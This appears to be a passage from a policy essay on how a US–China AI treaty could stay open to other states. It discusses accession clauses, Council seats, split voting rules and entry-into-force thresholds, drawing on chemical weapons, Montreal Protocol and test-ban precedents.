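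Clauses in the original agreement could reduce the problem. The simplest would let any state join once it met published conditions, without a vote by existing members. Another would automatically give a Council seat to any country that had more than a set share of the world's AI compute or made an essential part of the chip supply. The chemical weapons organisation similarly reserves seats on its council for countries with large chemical industries. Other seats would need to be filled by election, or most outside states would never hold one.

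An agreement could use different voting rules for decisions about safety and decisions about sharing benefits. The Montreal Protocol's members agreed in 1990 that some decisions would need a two-thirds majority, including most rich countries and most poor ones. In an AI agreement, the United States and China might keep the power to tighten a training limit quickly, while any cut in other members' access to existing models would need a majority of those members. The two-member Council's exclusive powers could also expire after, say, three years unless the other members renewed them. The limits would stay in force, so that a dispute over Council seats would not restart the AI race.

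No single holdout should be able to stop the wider agreement from taking effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries to take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it has still not taken effect.

Other countries could also organise before the two powers invite them to join. Eva B and co-authors propose that middle powers form their own agreement against superintelligence and use trade restrictions to press others, including the superpowers, to join. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for a fifth of the world's economy and population. Barrett's theory of coalitions gives reason to doubt that so many countries would accept the losses from restricting trade with the United States or China. A smaller group that only agreed on its terms for joining a two-power treaty would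 risk much less.

Two governments that promise to let others join their agreement can delete that promise as easily as they wrote it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers a partial remedy. It lets the parties to a treaty give a right to a country that hasn't signed, and if they meant the right to be permanent, they can't later take it away without that country's consent. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. If the two powers wrote the right to join in those terms, Brazil or Kenya would at least have legal grounds to object if the two tried to withdraw it.
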